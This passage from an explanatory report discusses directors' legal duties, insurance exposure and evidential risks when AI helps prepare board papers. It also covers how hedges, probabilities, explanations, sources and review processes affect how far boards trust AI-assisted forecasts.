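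However, she would be less likely to have to pay damages. Delaware directors breach their duty of care only through gross negligence, and most large companies have a clause that excuses directors from paying damages for it. The legislature allowed such clauses after *Smith v Van Gorkom* (1985), in which directors approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. The court found them grossly negligent because they had relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had not read the merger agreement. A board that sold a company based on a one-page AI-generated recommendation would be in a similar position.

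Delaware directors also have a duty of oversight. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and must not ignore its warnings. Goodwin argues that an AI tool which summarises board papers becomes part of that system, so failing to supervise the tool leaves a gap in the board's oversight. The argument is sound, but liability requires bad faith, which is very hard to prove. One director's unapproved summary would not be nearly enough to show it, but a board that kept using a tool it knew repeatedly left out safety warnings might be liable.

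Britain's Companies Act 2006 states the main principle more directly than the Australian Act. Section 173 requires a director to exercise independent judgment, so a director may take advice but must not let the adviser decide. Bell cites *Madoff Securities v Raven* (2013), in which an English judge said that a director who lets a dominant colleague "bamboozle" him into abandoning his responsibilities breaches his duty. Bell thinks AI can bamboozle people too, because its answers sound so confident.

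Section 174 requires a director to show the skill reasonably expected of anyone in that role, and to use any greater skill he or she has. A retired machine-learning engineer on a British board would therefore find it harder to defend accepting an obviously unreliable forecast than a retired banker would. Britain has no statutory version of the Australian business judgment rule, but its judges are slow to second-guess honest commercial decisions. A court can also excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably.

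Like Australia, South Africa has a business judgment rule in its companies legislation. Its governance code, King V, unlike the Australian statute, mentions AI, and calls for human oversight and a way to override the system. In a 1980 case, *Fisheries Development Corporation v Jorgensen*, the court said that directors may accept advice but must not do so blindly. Elani Vogel, a manager at the consultancy Loxton Forensics, recommends in an article for IT-Online that a human expert interpret and validate the AI's output before directors make up their own minds.

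This fits all four legal systems, which protect a director who relies on people more readily than one who relies on software. But that protection is only useful if the expert checks the AI's work. When the Australian government hired Deloitte, the firm's human experts missed sources that AI had invented.

### A possible duty to use AI

Some legal scholars think that directors could one day breach their duties by *not* using AI. Bell discusses three of them. Patrick O'Malley starts from the Delaware rule that directors must inform themselves of the material facts reasonably available to them. AI makes many more facts available, for example about the value of an acquisition or the accuracy of a set of accounts. He argues that courts will therefore increasingly ask whether a board used the tools that could have found those facts. Florian Möslein suggests that the duty to be informed may grow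 into a duty to obtain AI predictions. Andrew Godwin claims more narrowly that, in Australia, help from AI is likely to be relevant when a director has to show that a belief was rational.

In the Star case, the non-executives won partly because the warnings were in appendices and nothing had prompted them to look further. Late-2026 tools are good at searching hundreds of pages for signs of money laundering. If a director had run such a search and read the results, they would have had reason to be suspicious, and therefore a duty to inquire. A director who never searches may thus be safer in court than one who searches and then does too little, which gives directors a reason not to search. A duty to use AI would remove this advantage.

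Bell replies that academics who would have boards consult the whole "universe" of digital information may be asking too much, because boards often have to decide quickly. In his view, directors should ask whether they have enough reliable information to decide, rather than whether they have consulted everything. He also mentions an American judge's remark that how much information to gather is itself a business judgment, which courts are badly placed to review. But for decisions that involve large volumes of data, he suggests that directors may benefit from asking whether they have consulted suitable AI programs to support or check their own view.

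A general duty to use AI looks unlikely in the near future, since no statute mentions one and judges tend to leave methods to directors. A narrower duty is more plausible, because the law measures directors against a reasonable person in the same position, and what is reasonable changes as habits change. For example, a finance director who refused to use a spreadsheet today would be careless, though the same refusal was cautious in 1980. According to Gilbert + Tobin, lawyers in Britain have already heard warnings that they could be negligent if they fail to use AI where a competent colleague would. In a March 2026 speech, ASIC's then chair, Joe Longo, told directors that every one of them "should embrace AI", but he was not stating a legal rule.

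In the factory example, such a duty would probably fall first on managers. If the company had an approved tool that could search the Northfield contract and its schedules in a minute, a manager would find it hard to defend telling the board there was no fee without using the tool or reading the contract. Grant's role would be to ask the manager how he knew there was no fee.

### Prompts as evidence

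The Krafton chats reached the court through discovery, the process in which parties to a lawsuit generally have to hand over relevant documents. Bell expects directors' use of AI to produce a "new avalanche" of such material, and expects lawyers to use it in cross-examination. A prompt can be more damaging than a formal paper, since people type questions to a chatbot that they would never put in minutes. If Grant had asked for "reasons to close the factory that the board will accept", she would have trouble convincing a judge that she had an open mind.

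A log can help a director too. Signed minutes are evidence of what happened at a meeting under Australian law, and Justice Lee relied heavily on Star's minutes. But minutes show little about how each director prepared. A record of Grant asking the tool for the strongest case against closure, then following up with the finance director, would be good evidence of an inquiring mind.

Legal advice raises a separate problem. Confidential communications between a client and a lawyer are normally privileged, meaning that the other side can't demand to see them. Sharing them with an outsider can destroy the privilege. Goodwin describes two American decisions from February 2026 that show how unsettled this is for AI:

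- In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant had used a public AI tool on his own initiative to generate documents. The judge held that they were not privileged. An AI tool is not a lawyer, and its terms allowed the provider to share users' data.
- In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman representing herself had used AI to prepare her case. The judge protected her prompts under a different rule, which covers material that people prepare for litigation. That protection disappears only if the material reaches an opponent, and the AI tool was not one.

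Neither decision involved a board, and trial judges in other courts don't have to follow them, but directors can still learn from them. If Grant pastes a lawyer's advice on the Northfield contract into her personal chatbot account, the company may lose the right to keep that advice from Northfield. Goodwin recommends using a business tool whose supplier has promised confidentiality, and involving the lawyers before putting legal advice into it.

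Deleting the chat afterwards is not a reliable solution. In a copyright case, an American court ordered a major AI provider to preserve chats that its users had deleted, although the order exempted customers with certain business agreements. Deleting chats after trouble has started also looks bad, as it did for Krafton's chief executive. A fixed deletion schedule is easier to defend, provided the company suspends it when a lawsuit is likely.

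Companies that use AI to transcribe board meetings create still more evidence. If a full transcript survives alongside short approved minutes, an opponent can argue that the minutes left out the real discussion. Bell worries more that directors will stop speaking frankly if they know a machine is recording them. One supplier offers to delete the transcript once it has produced the minutes, but then nobody can check the minutes against it for AI errors.

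### Directors' insurance

Most large companies buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which pays legal costs and many of the damages if someone sues their directors. Until recently these policies seldom mentioned AI, so they covered AI-related claims by default. Fenwick's *End Silent AI* calls this "silent AI" coverage, and some insurers are now withdrawing it.

The broadest known example is the "absolute" exclusion from the American insurer Berkley. It removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, as National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reports. According to Policyholder Pulse, it also excludes claims over a company's statements about AI, alleged breaches of AI laws, and demands to investigate or monitor AI risks. It defines AI very broadly, starting with "any machine-based system". A director could therefore lose cover both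 for using AI and for failing to supervise it.

With this exclusion in the policy, Grant's insurer could argue that the claim against her arose from her use of the tool. It might make a similar argument if only the finance director had used AI, to summarise the contract. Courts often interpret exclusions narrowly, so the insurer might not succeed, but Grant could have to pay her own lawyers until the dispute was resolved.

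It isn't clear how many D&O policies contain such terms. Buchalter's *Are You Covered for the Risk?* (2026) says only that some insurers are developing them. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) describes a standard exclusion for generative AI that the insurance data company Verisk introduced this year and that may spread widely. It applies to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage, so it doesn't change directors' cover. Much of the writing on this subject comes from law firms that act for policyholders and gain business when policyholders are alarmed. Some insurers, including Munich Re, have begun to sell policies specifically for AI risks.

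Boards may also be able to negotiate the exclusion. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions Are Here, but Negotiable* (2026) advises companies not to accept the insurer's first wording. A manufacturer could, for example, ask its insurer to limit the exclusion to AI products it sells, so that the policy would still pay for Grant's defence.

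## How a board paper can show what is known and what is uncertain

Directors who can't test an AI-generated forecast have to judge it from what comes with it, such as a warning, the word "probably", a percentage, an explanation, a footnote or a label about the use of AI. Each of these should change their trust only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones, or the reverse, and several appear about equally often with both.

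Suppose a manufacturer is thinking of buying a smaller rival, Calder. A manager uses an AI system to help write the board paper, which contains this forecast:

*Buying Calder will add £3 million to our annual profit by 2029.*

Suppose for simplicity that the company gains £10 million overall if Calder reaches that target and loses £15 million if it doesn't. The purchase then makes money on average only if the probability of success is above 60 per cent (15 ÷ (10 + 15)). The bare claim includes no probability for directors to compare with that figure, so they can only believe it, disbelieve it or ask the manager how he knows.

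A general warning, such as "AI helped to prepare this pack, which may contain errors", helps little because it applies equally to every sentence, as do the warnings that developers put on screen. There seem to be no experiments on how such warnings affect directors or managers. The experiments on the other signals were mostly done with members of the public recruited online.

### Hedges

The manager could add one word:

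*Buying Calder will probably add £3 million to our annual profit by 2029.*

Directors now know that the manager has doubts, and can ask how serious they are. People respond strongly to such wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4 per cent of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 96 per cent for "I am certain it's". The figure was 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68 per cent for "I'm fairly sure it's", though many writers would use the two interchangeably. Each figure seems to rest on only about 25 responses, so the difference between those two could be chance.

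In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges improve people's decisions. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". This group agreed with the AI 74.8 per cent of the time and got 72.8 per cent of the questions right, compared with 80.9 per cent and 63.9 per cent for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which could be due to chance. People who had no AI did about as well as the first-person group, getting 74.2 per cent right.

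The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so they didn't show which answers were wrong. They helped mainly because the AI was wrong half the time, which made almost any extra doubt useful. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy from 92.2 to 89.2 per cent when the AI was right, and raised it from 43.6 to 52.0 per cent when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same with a better system, random hedges would do more harm than good once the system was right more than about 74 per cent of the time (8.4 ÷ (8.4 + 3.0)). A manager who adds "may" or "potentially" to every sentence could therefore make the board's decisions slightly worse.

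Hedges work much better on the statements that are doubtful. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 210 people judge recordings of a puzzle in which a person described a piece and an AI system tried to place it. People who saw only the system's usual message, and not the piece it had chosen, accepted 78 per cent of its wrong moves and did no better than guessing at telling right moves from wrong ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece, plus a hedge on moves they knew to be wrong. With both, people accepted 36 per cent of the wrong moves and still accepted 74 per cent of the right ones.

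In real work, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. Poelitz and colleagues placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, but this barely distinguished right moves from wrong ones, and the hedges could do more harm than good. Precise descriptions are easier for a board paper to adopt than hedges. If a manager writes "the supply contract of 4 March 2024, including its schedules" instead of "the contract", a director who knows of a later version will spot the mistake.

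### What "probably" means

Two directors can both accept that Calder will "probably" succeed but have quite different chances in mind. Some professions have tried to solve this by giving each word a range of probabilities. American intelligence agencies use a scale from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets their standards for analysis. It treats "probable" as the same as "likely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale.

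| Term | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap because anything "very likely" is also "likely". The choice of scale would matter for Calder. At 55 per cent, the bottom of the intelligence agencies' range for "likely", the purchase would lose £1.25 million on average. At 66 per cent, the bottom of the IPCC's range, it would gain £1.5 million. If the board paper says only "likely", directors may approve the purchase with different probabilities in mind.

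Both organisations also separate how likely something is from how good the evidence is. A manager can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but much less confident that a new product has a 50 per cent chance of selling. The intelligence directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

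Defining probability terms in a scale at the back of a report doesn't fully prevent misreading. In a 24-country study led by the psychologist David Budescu, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought readers closer to the intended meaning, and a manager can do this with only a few extra characters.

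AI systems add another step at which the meaning of a probability term can change. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on 11 of these terms, and compared the results with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the terms in the same order as people did, but they put "possible" at about 51 per cent on average, while the human average was about 37. People also disagree with each other about the word, as some take it to mean almost no chance and others about 50 per cent. If a manager's notes say that a customer's departure is "possible" and a model turns this into a percentage, the reported risk could rise by about 14 percentage points with no new evidence.

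When a model chooses its own hedging words, it may not use them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's real confidence in a sentence by repeating the question and counting how often the new answers contradicted it. They then used each hedge's average confidence on one set of questions to predict the model's confidence on others. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 11 points on similar questions and 26 points on different kinds. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they were off by only 8 and 12 points. A company that has learned what "likely" means in its AI system's contract summaries therefore shouldn't assume that it means the same in a sales forecast.

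A model's hedging words can still give some indication of whether its answer is right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 uncertainty phrases and used them to score two models' hedges. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, but GPT-4o's hedges did worse than chance on a set of school mathematics problems.

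### Probabilities and their basis

A third version of the forecast replaces "probably" with a number and explains where it came from:

*We put the chance that Calder will add at least £3 million to our annual profit by 2029 at 65 per cent. Of 20 similar purchases in our industry, 11 (55 per cent) reached their profit target. We added ten points because Calder's two largest customers have contracts until 2031.*

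Directors can now compare the 65 per cent estimate with the 60 per cent they need, and see that the decision is close, which the bare claim did not show. Past purchases alone give 55 per cent, which would not justify buying Calder, so the decision depends on the ten points added for the customer contracts. A director who doubts those contracts knows to ask about them. The 55 per cent is also uncertain, because it is based on only 20 purchases and chance alone could move it by about 20 points either way.

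The 65 per cent could easily mislead without the two sentences about its basis. A precise figure looks like the result of a calculation, but a model can generate one as easily as it generates "probably". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94 per cent, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Newer models may well do better, but a director still needs to know whether a percentage came from past cases, a person's judgement or a chatbot's reply.

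People do take such figures into account. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI system's certainty was high, though by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. But Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which people followed high-confidence recommendations more often without making better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In another, people paid more attention to how often they had seen the AI get things right than to its stated confidence. That seems sensible, and it suggests that a board paper could also show how the same team's earlier 65 per cent forecasts turned out, if records exist.

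### Explanations

The manager might instead add a page of reasons why Calder will succeed. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much readers can learn from such explanations. They showed 301 Americans questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

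One of their measures is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The models' own probabilities scored 75 to 78 per cent, but readers' confidence scored only 59 to 60 per cent. The probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers were doubtful, and very little of it reached the readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the answers were right.

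In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a director doubts a forecast and the manager asks the model for another page of explanation, the director may agree even though the forecast is no better.

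Steyvers and colleagues then looked at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's own probability, such as "I am not sure" when that probability was low. In these cases, readers' confidence matched the AI's actual accuracy much more closely. Yet their own answers did not improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Directors are in a better position, since they can send a doubtful forecast back to someone who knows the business. But they should be wary of relying on their own familiarity with a subject, because participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not noticeably better at judging the AI's answers on it.

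Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, with answers from a fictional model that was wrong half the time.

| What people saw | Agreed when the answer was right | Agreed when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
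| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with wrong answers in the first row because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. People rated the justification at about 5.5 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong, so a convincing explanation did not indicate that the answer was right.

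This doesn't mean managers should leave explanations out. If people had behaved the same way with a model that was right more than about 57 per cent of the time, those who saw both an explanation and sources would have got more questions right than those who saw only sources. An explanation can also expose a false assumption. In the Calder forecast, "because Calder's two largest customers have contracts until 2031" is more useful than "because Calder has strong customer relationships". The two are equally persuasive, but someone can look up the contracts, while the claim about relationships is almost impossible to check.

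Boards also face questions with no right answer, such as how much risk to take for growth. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied advice on questions of this kind from private life, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation. They measured the values of 121 people and showed them replies from three AI advisers:

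- One recommended the option that the person's values favoured, for reasons based on those values.
- One recommended the same option for reasons based on a competing value.
- One used the person's own values to argue for the opposite option.

When people chose an adviser to consult, 40 per cent of the choices went to the one that argued for the opposite option. The adviser that matched both their values and their favoured option got 31 per cent, and the third got 29 per cent. People were warier of letting an adviser act for them. They rejected all three in 38 per cent of those choices, compared with 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult on a new task.

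In this study, "right" only meant matching a person's values, so despite its title, the study doesn't show whether people notice when a correct answer rests on faulty reasoning. It does suggest that directors may welcome a case against buying Calder if it starts from something they care about, such as keeping debt low. A board paper can help by stating the aim behind each argument.

### Sources

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a good signal should. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that difference may be because more careful people open sources. Most people who opened one still got the question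 wrong, even though the researchers had made sure the sources were real and relevant.

A source is most useful when a director can check it quickly. "Source: customer contracts" could mean 200 pages in a lawyer's office, while "clause 11, page 38, copied below" takes a few seconds to read. A citation can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Deloitte's report for the Australian government, for example, cited sources that did not exist. Perhaps more often, the source exists but doesn't support the claim. Directors should give a footnoted claim more weight only if someone has checked it against the source.

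### Answers that disagree

Some contradictions are visible within a single answer. One wrong explanation in the same experiment stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 83.3 per cent of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7 per cent when it contradicted itself, so contradictions reduced agreement, but most people still accepted the answer. Kim and colleagues tested only three self-contradictory explanations, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

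Disagreement can also appear when a manager asks an AI system the same question twice. Suppose the system is right 98 per cent of the time. When it is right, a second run gives the same answer 97 per cent of the time. When it is wrong, a second run repeats the mistake 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because both runs use the same out-of-date contract. These numbers are invented, but they show how unequal the two results are as evidence:

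- If the runs disagree, the chance that the first answer is wrong rises from 2 per cent to about 21 per cent.
- If they agree, it falls only to about 1.2 per cent.

Disagreement between answers is a good reason to check them, but agreement is only slightly reassuring. A manager who runs a forecast several times and reports only the version he likes best hides how much the results varied, which is more useful to know. If the AI system forecasts £3 million and the finance team forecasts £2.2 million, the paper should give both figures and explain the gap, because an average of £2.6 million would look more certain than either.

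### Labels for AI use

Justice Lee's remarks in the Star case encourage managers to disclose how they used AI, but an "AI-assisted" label doesn't disclose much because it could refer to a spelling check or to the whole Calder forecast. Companies can be just as vague in public. Bell found that some of Australia's largest listed companies report a commitment to responsible AI without detailing what that means.

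A label saying that AI was used should lower a director's trust only if AI does the particular task worse than the manager would have alone. AI may be better than a manager at finding a clause in a long contract, and a director who discounts every labelled paper will reject good work. A missing label also doesn't prove that a person wrote the paper. Nobody seems to have tested how directors react to these labels.

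The warning on the Financial Reporting Council's online governance code is a better model, because in it the Council tells readers what the AI tool did and that nobody has checked the result.

### The complete forecast

The last version of the Calder forecast adds the sources, the work the AI system did, the name of the person who checked it and what would change the conclusion:

*We put the chance that Calder will add at least £3 million to our annual profit by 2029 at 65 per cent, assuming that its largest customer stays. Of 20 similar purchases in our industry (listed in appendix B), 11 reached their profit target. We added ten points because Calder's two largest customers have contracts until 2031.*

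*An AI system found the 20 purchases and drafted this forecast. Priya Shah in finance compared all 20 results with the buyers' accounts and read both customer contracts. She did not search for purchases that the system had missed. Clause 11 of the largest customer's contract (copied in appendix C) lets it leave if Calder is sold. If it left, we would put the chance at about 30 per cent.*

With this version, a director can find the weak point without knowing anything about language models. Suppose the sales director thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the customer will leave. The overall chance of success is then 58 per cent (0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 30), below the 60 per cent the company needs. The board could reject the purchase, offer a lower price, or agree to buy only if the customer first promises in writing to stay. The earlier versions gave directors no reason to consider that condition,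 because none mentioned clause 11.

The director also knows whom to ask and what Shah did not check. If the AI system was more likely to find successful purchases, because companies publicise those more than failures, the true success rate could be well below 55 per cent. Shah's comparison with the accounts would not reveal this, because every result on the list could still be accurate.

This version is more than ten times as long as the bare claim, and few directors would want a manager to treat every sentence in a 220-page pack this way. The extra detail is justified where a plausible change in one statement would change the vote. For Calder, that means the chance of success and the customer's right to leave, but probably not the company's history or its managers' biographies.

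## How a board can check AI-assisted work

The complete Calder forecast names the person who checked it. That should reassure directors only if her check could have found a mistake, and every kind of check misses some mistakes.

In the example of the manufacturer considering closing a factory, a manager uses an AI system to help write the board paper, which makes 40 factual claims. Two are false. One is that the company can end the Northfield agreement without a fee, when the fee is £4 million, and the other is the year the factory opened. People at the company have several chances to catch these mistakes before the board votes, and one opportunity to record its decision.

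| Step | Who does it | What it can catch | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a tool | Company secretary, with IT staff and lawyers | Leaks of confidential papers | Judgment |
| Check the draft | The manager who wrote it | Claims that don't match their source, missing warnings | Experiments, though not on board papers |
| Disclose the AI's role and the checks | The same manager | Claims that nobody has checked | Judgment |
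| Review the paper independently | Someone outside the project, such as the company's lawyer | Wrong or incomplete source documents | Long practice in banks |
| Question the managers | Directors | False assumptions, missing alternatives | Mostly judgment |
| Write the minutes | Company secretary | Later confusion about what the board accepted | Courts' use of minutes as evidence |

### From the draft to the minutes

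The company secretary organises the board's meetings and keeps its records. AICD sees the secretary as a gatekeeper who makes sure that managers' papers don't rely on AI without human verification. A secretary can do this without technical skill, for example by sending back a paper that gives no sources for its main figures.

An approved AI tool can still expose confidential information. In *Using AI on board papers* (Bolton, 2026), technology lawyer Valeska Bloch says a company's own AI system may make board papers accessible to other staff unless someone sets up internal barriers. Workers at the factory could then find out about the closure by searching the system before the board had voted. AICD recommends tools that limit what each person can see according to their role.

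The manager's main check is to open the contract and compare it with the draft. This catches a misreading, but not a fee in a schedule that the manager never had. The manager can also ask the model to reconsider its advice from the perspective of cause and effect, which takes about a minute. In Okumura's experiment, this request brought back most of the missing warnings. Few other checks have such direct evidence, but this one only helps with claims about causes.

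*AI at the board table*, by the law firm Lander & Rogers, advises boards to make managers disclose their use of AI and their verification of the result. The verification matters more. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an American bank regulator, stated in a footnote to a document that AI had helped to prepare it and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved it. The footnote discloses more than most official documents do, but a reader can't tell from it whether the human compared each statement with its source or only improved the wording.

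The company's lawyer could be the independent reviewer for the factory paper. She should get the Northfield contract from the legal department's files, not the manager's folder, because she would make the same mistake if the schedule were missing.

AICD advises directors to give their own views in a meeting before anyone prompts an AI tool, so that its answer doesn't anchor the discussion. AICD seems to base this advice on interviews, not on a test, but it fits the earlier calculation, in which ten directors who had all consulted the same AI were less accurate as a group. AICD also advises against using a tool during a meeting if nobody there can verify its output. If a director does ask one about the fee and gets "no fee applies", the board can make its approval conditional on the lawyer's confirmation.

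The minutes should then show what directors did with the answer. The consultancy Treliant, in *Governance setting the stage for credible challenge*, contrasts two styles of minute that bank examiners might read. The better one records that directors questioned the cause of an amber rating for liquidity, and how management responded. The weaker one records that "A discussion ensued." For the factory, a useful minute might be:

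*Directors asked who had read the whole Northfield contract. The company's lawyer confirmed a £4 million fee under schedule 3. The board rejected the "no fee" figure and asked for a revised budget.*

A company that records rejections as well as acceptances can go back a year later and count how often each was a mistake.

### Which claims to check first

Suppose the lawyer has time to check 10 of the 40 claims and picks them at random. The chance that both false claims are among the 30 she doesn't check is:

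(30 ÷ 40) × (29 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.56

She therefore has about a 44 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim. The same method gives the other figures in this table, assuming she recognises every false claim she checks.

| Claims checked at random | Finds at least one false claim | Finds both | Finds the "no fee" claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 1% | 13% |
| 10 | 44% | 6% | 25% |
| 20 | 76% | 24% | 50% |
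| 27 | 90% | 45% | 68% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

She would need to check 27 of the 40 claims to have a 90 per cent chance of finding an error, and she might find only the wrong opening year, which has no bearing on the vote. To have the same chance of catching the "no fee" claim, she would need to check 36.

A director will do much better if she starts with the claims that could change the decision. Suppose the paper estimates that closing the factory will leave the company £3 million better off. A £4 million fee left out of the estimate would turn that gain into a £1 million loss. Errors in the redundancy costs, the sale price of the site or the cost of making the goods elsewhere might also reverse the result. If she checks these four figures against complete documents, she will find the false one.

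She can then pick her other six claims at random, preferably without telling the manager which ones. These have only a one-in-six chance of including the opening year, but they would very likely expose a widespread problem. If the AI system had drawn half of the remaining 36 claims from last year's accounts, and those were all now wrong, six random checks would find at least one error about 99 per cent of the time.

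If the draft doesn't mention termination fees at all, checking all 40 of its claims would not reveal the omission. The lawyer can guard against this by listing what a closure paper should cover before she reads the draft. Nobody seems to have tested how well such lists work on AI-assisted papers, but they take little effort.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have a more formal version of independent review, because they depend on mathematical models to set prices, predict which borrowers will default and work out how much capital they need. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), sound practice includes "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. Those experts need three things:

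- enough expertise to find the problem
- enough independence to be objective about it
- enough standing in the organisation to have it fixed

Reviewers often lack the authority to make anyone act on their objections. At Krafton, Maria Park gave the chief executive a sound warning about the earnout, but she could not make him act on it. The lawyer reviewing the factory paper needs the right to hold it back, or at least to put her objection to the board in her own words.

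The Federal Reserve adds that the quality of a review depends on its rigour, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. Deloitte was a large outside firm, but its review of Horizon did not test the system's calculations. A junior lawyer who opens the contract may check the work better than an outside firm that reads the company's AI policy.

Some of the bank guidance also applies when a board paper arrives late. Banks normally validate a model before they first use it, but the Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent need may require using it sooner. In that case, the bank should tell users about the model's limitations and restrict how they use it. A board that has to vote the next day can similarly ask which decisive claims remain unchecked and approve only the part of the plan that doesn't depend on them.

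### What the bank rules cover now

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the American guidance on model risk from 2011, with revised guidance, SR 26-2. Many articles about AI governance still refer to SR 11-7. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the older documents that the agencies withdrew at the same time.

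The new guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), so it covers a conventional machine-learning model that predicts loan defaults but not a ChatGPT summary of that model's results. The guidance is not enforceable, but regulators can still act against a bank whose poor management of models is unsafe or breaks the law.

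The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), published the same day, said that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

The OCC then issued a framework for its own examiners on 4 November, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is mostly a new name for AI, which the OCC adopted after a presidential order. The framework, which contains the footnote about AI assistance, applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and includes independent challenge among the areas examiners may look at. But it creates no supervisory expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out.

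Its most useful idea for a board is to match the controls to the consequences of a failure. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts (OCC, 2026). By the same reasoning, the factory's termination fee needs a careful check and the factory's history needs little checking, regardless of how good the model is.

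Britain's equivalent is *SS1/23* (2023), published by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It sets out five principles for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA has since updated the statement, and the latest version is on the Bank of England's website.

In slides for its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the PRA described SS1/23 as covering "all model types", including AI and machine learning. That is broad enough to include generative AI, though the slides don't name it, and banks seem to assume that SS1/23 applies. The Bank of England (2026) reports that several participants at its meetings with banks and insurers thought their usual way of validating models would not be sustainable as generative AI spread, because it depends on understanding how a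 model turns inputs into outputs. They no longer considered this practical for complex systems and wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring results. According to a letter from Breeden and Woods, two senior Bank of England officials, most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, which is unsurprising because their firms would have to follow them.

In its slides, the PRA also warns directors about charts of the "most important factors" behind a machine-learning forecast. The usual tools for making these charts assume that the inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of business data. If a retailer always raises its advertising budget and cuts its prices in the same months, the chart may credit advertising for sales that came from the lower prices. In the PRA's research, these tools often ranked the inputs in the wrong order.

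Some regulators now doubt that having a person review what an AI system does, known as a "human in the loop", is the right safeguard. Officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Their doubt is reasonable for a system that takes 10,000 actions a day, but it applies much less to a factory closure, where a lawyer can read the contract before the board votes.

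### What Australian guidance asks for

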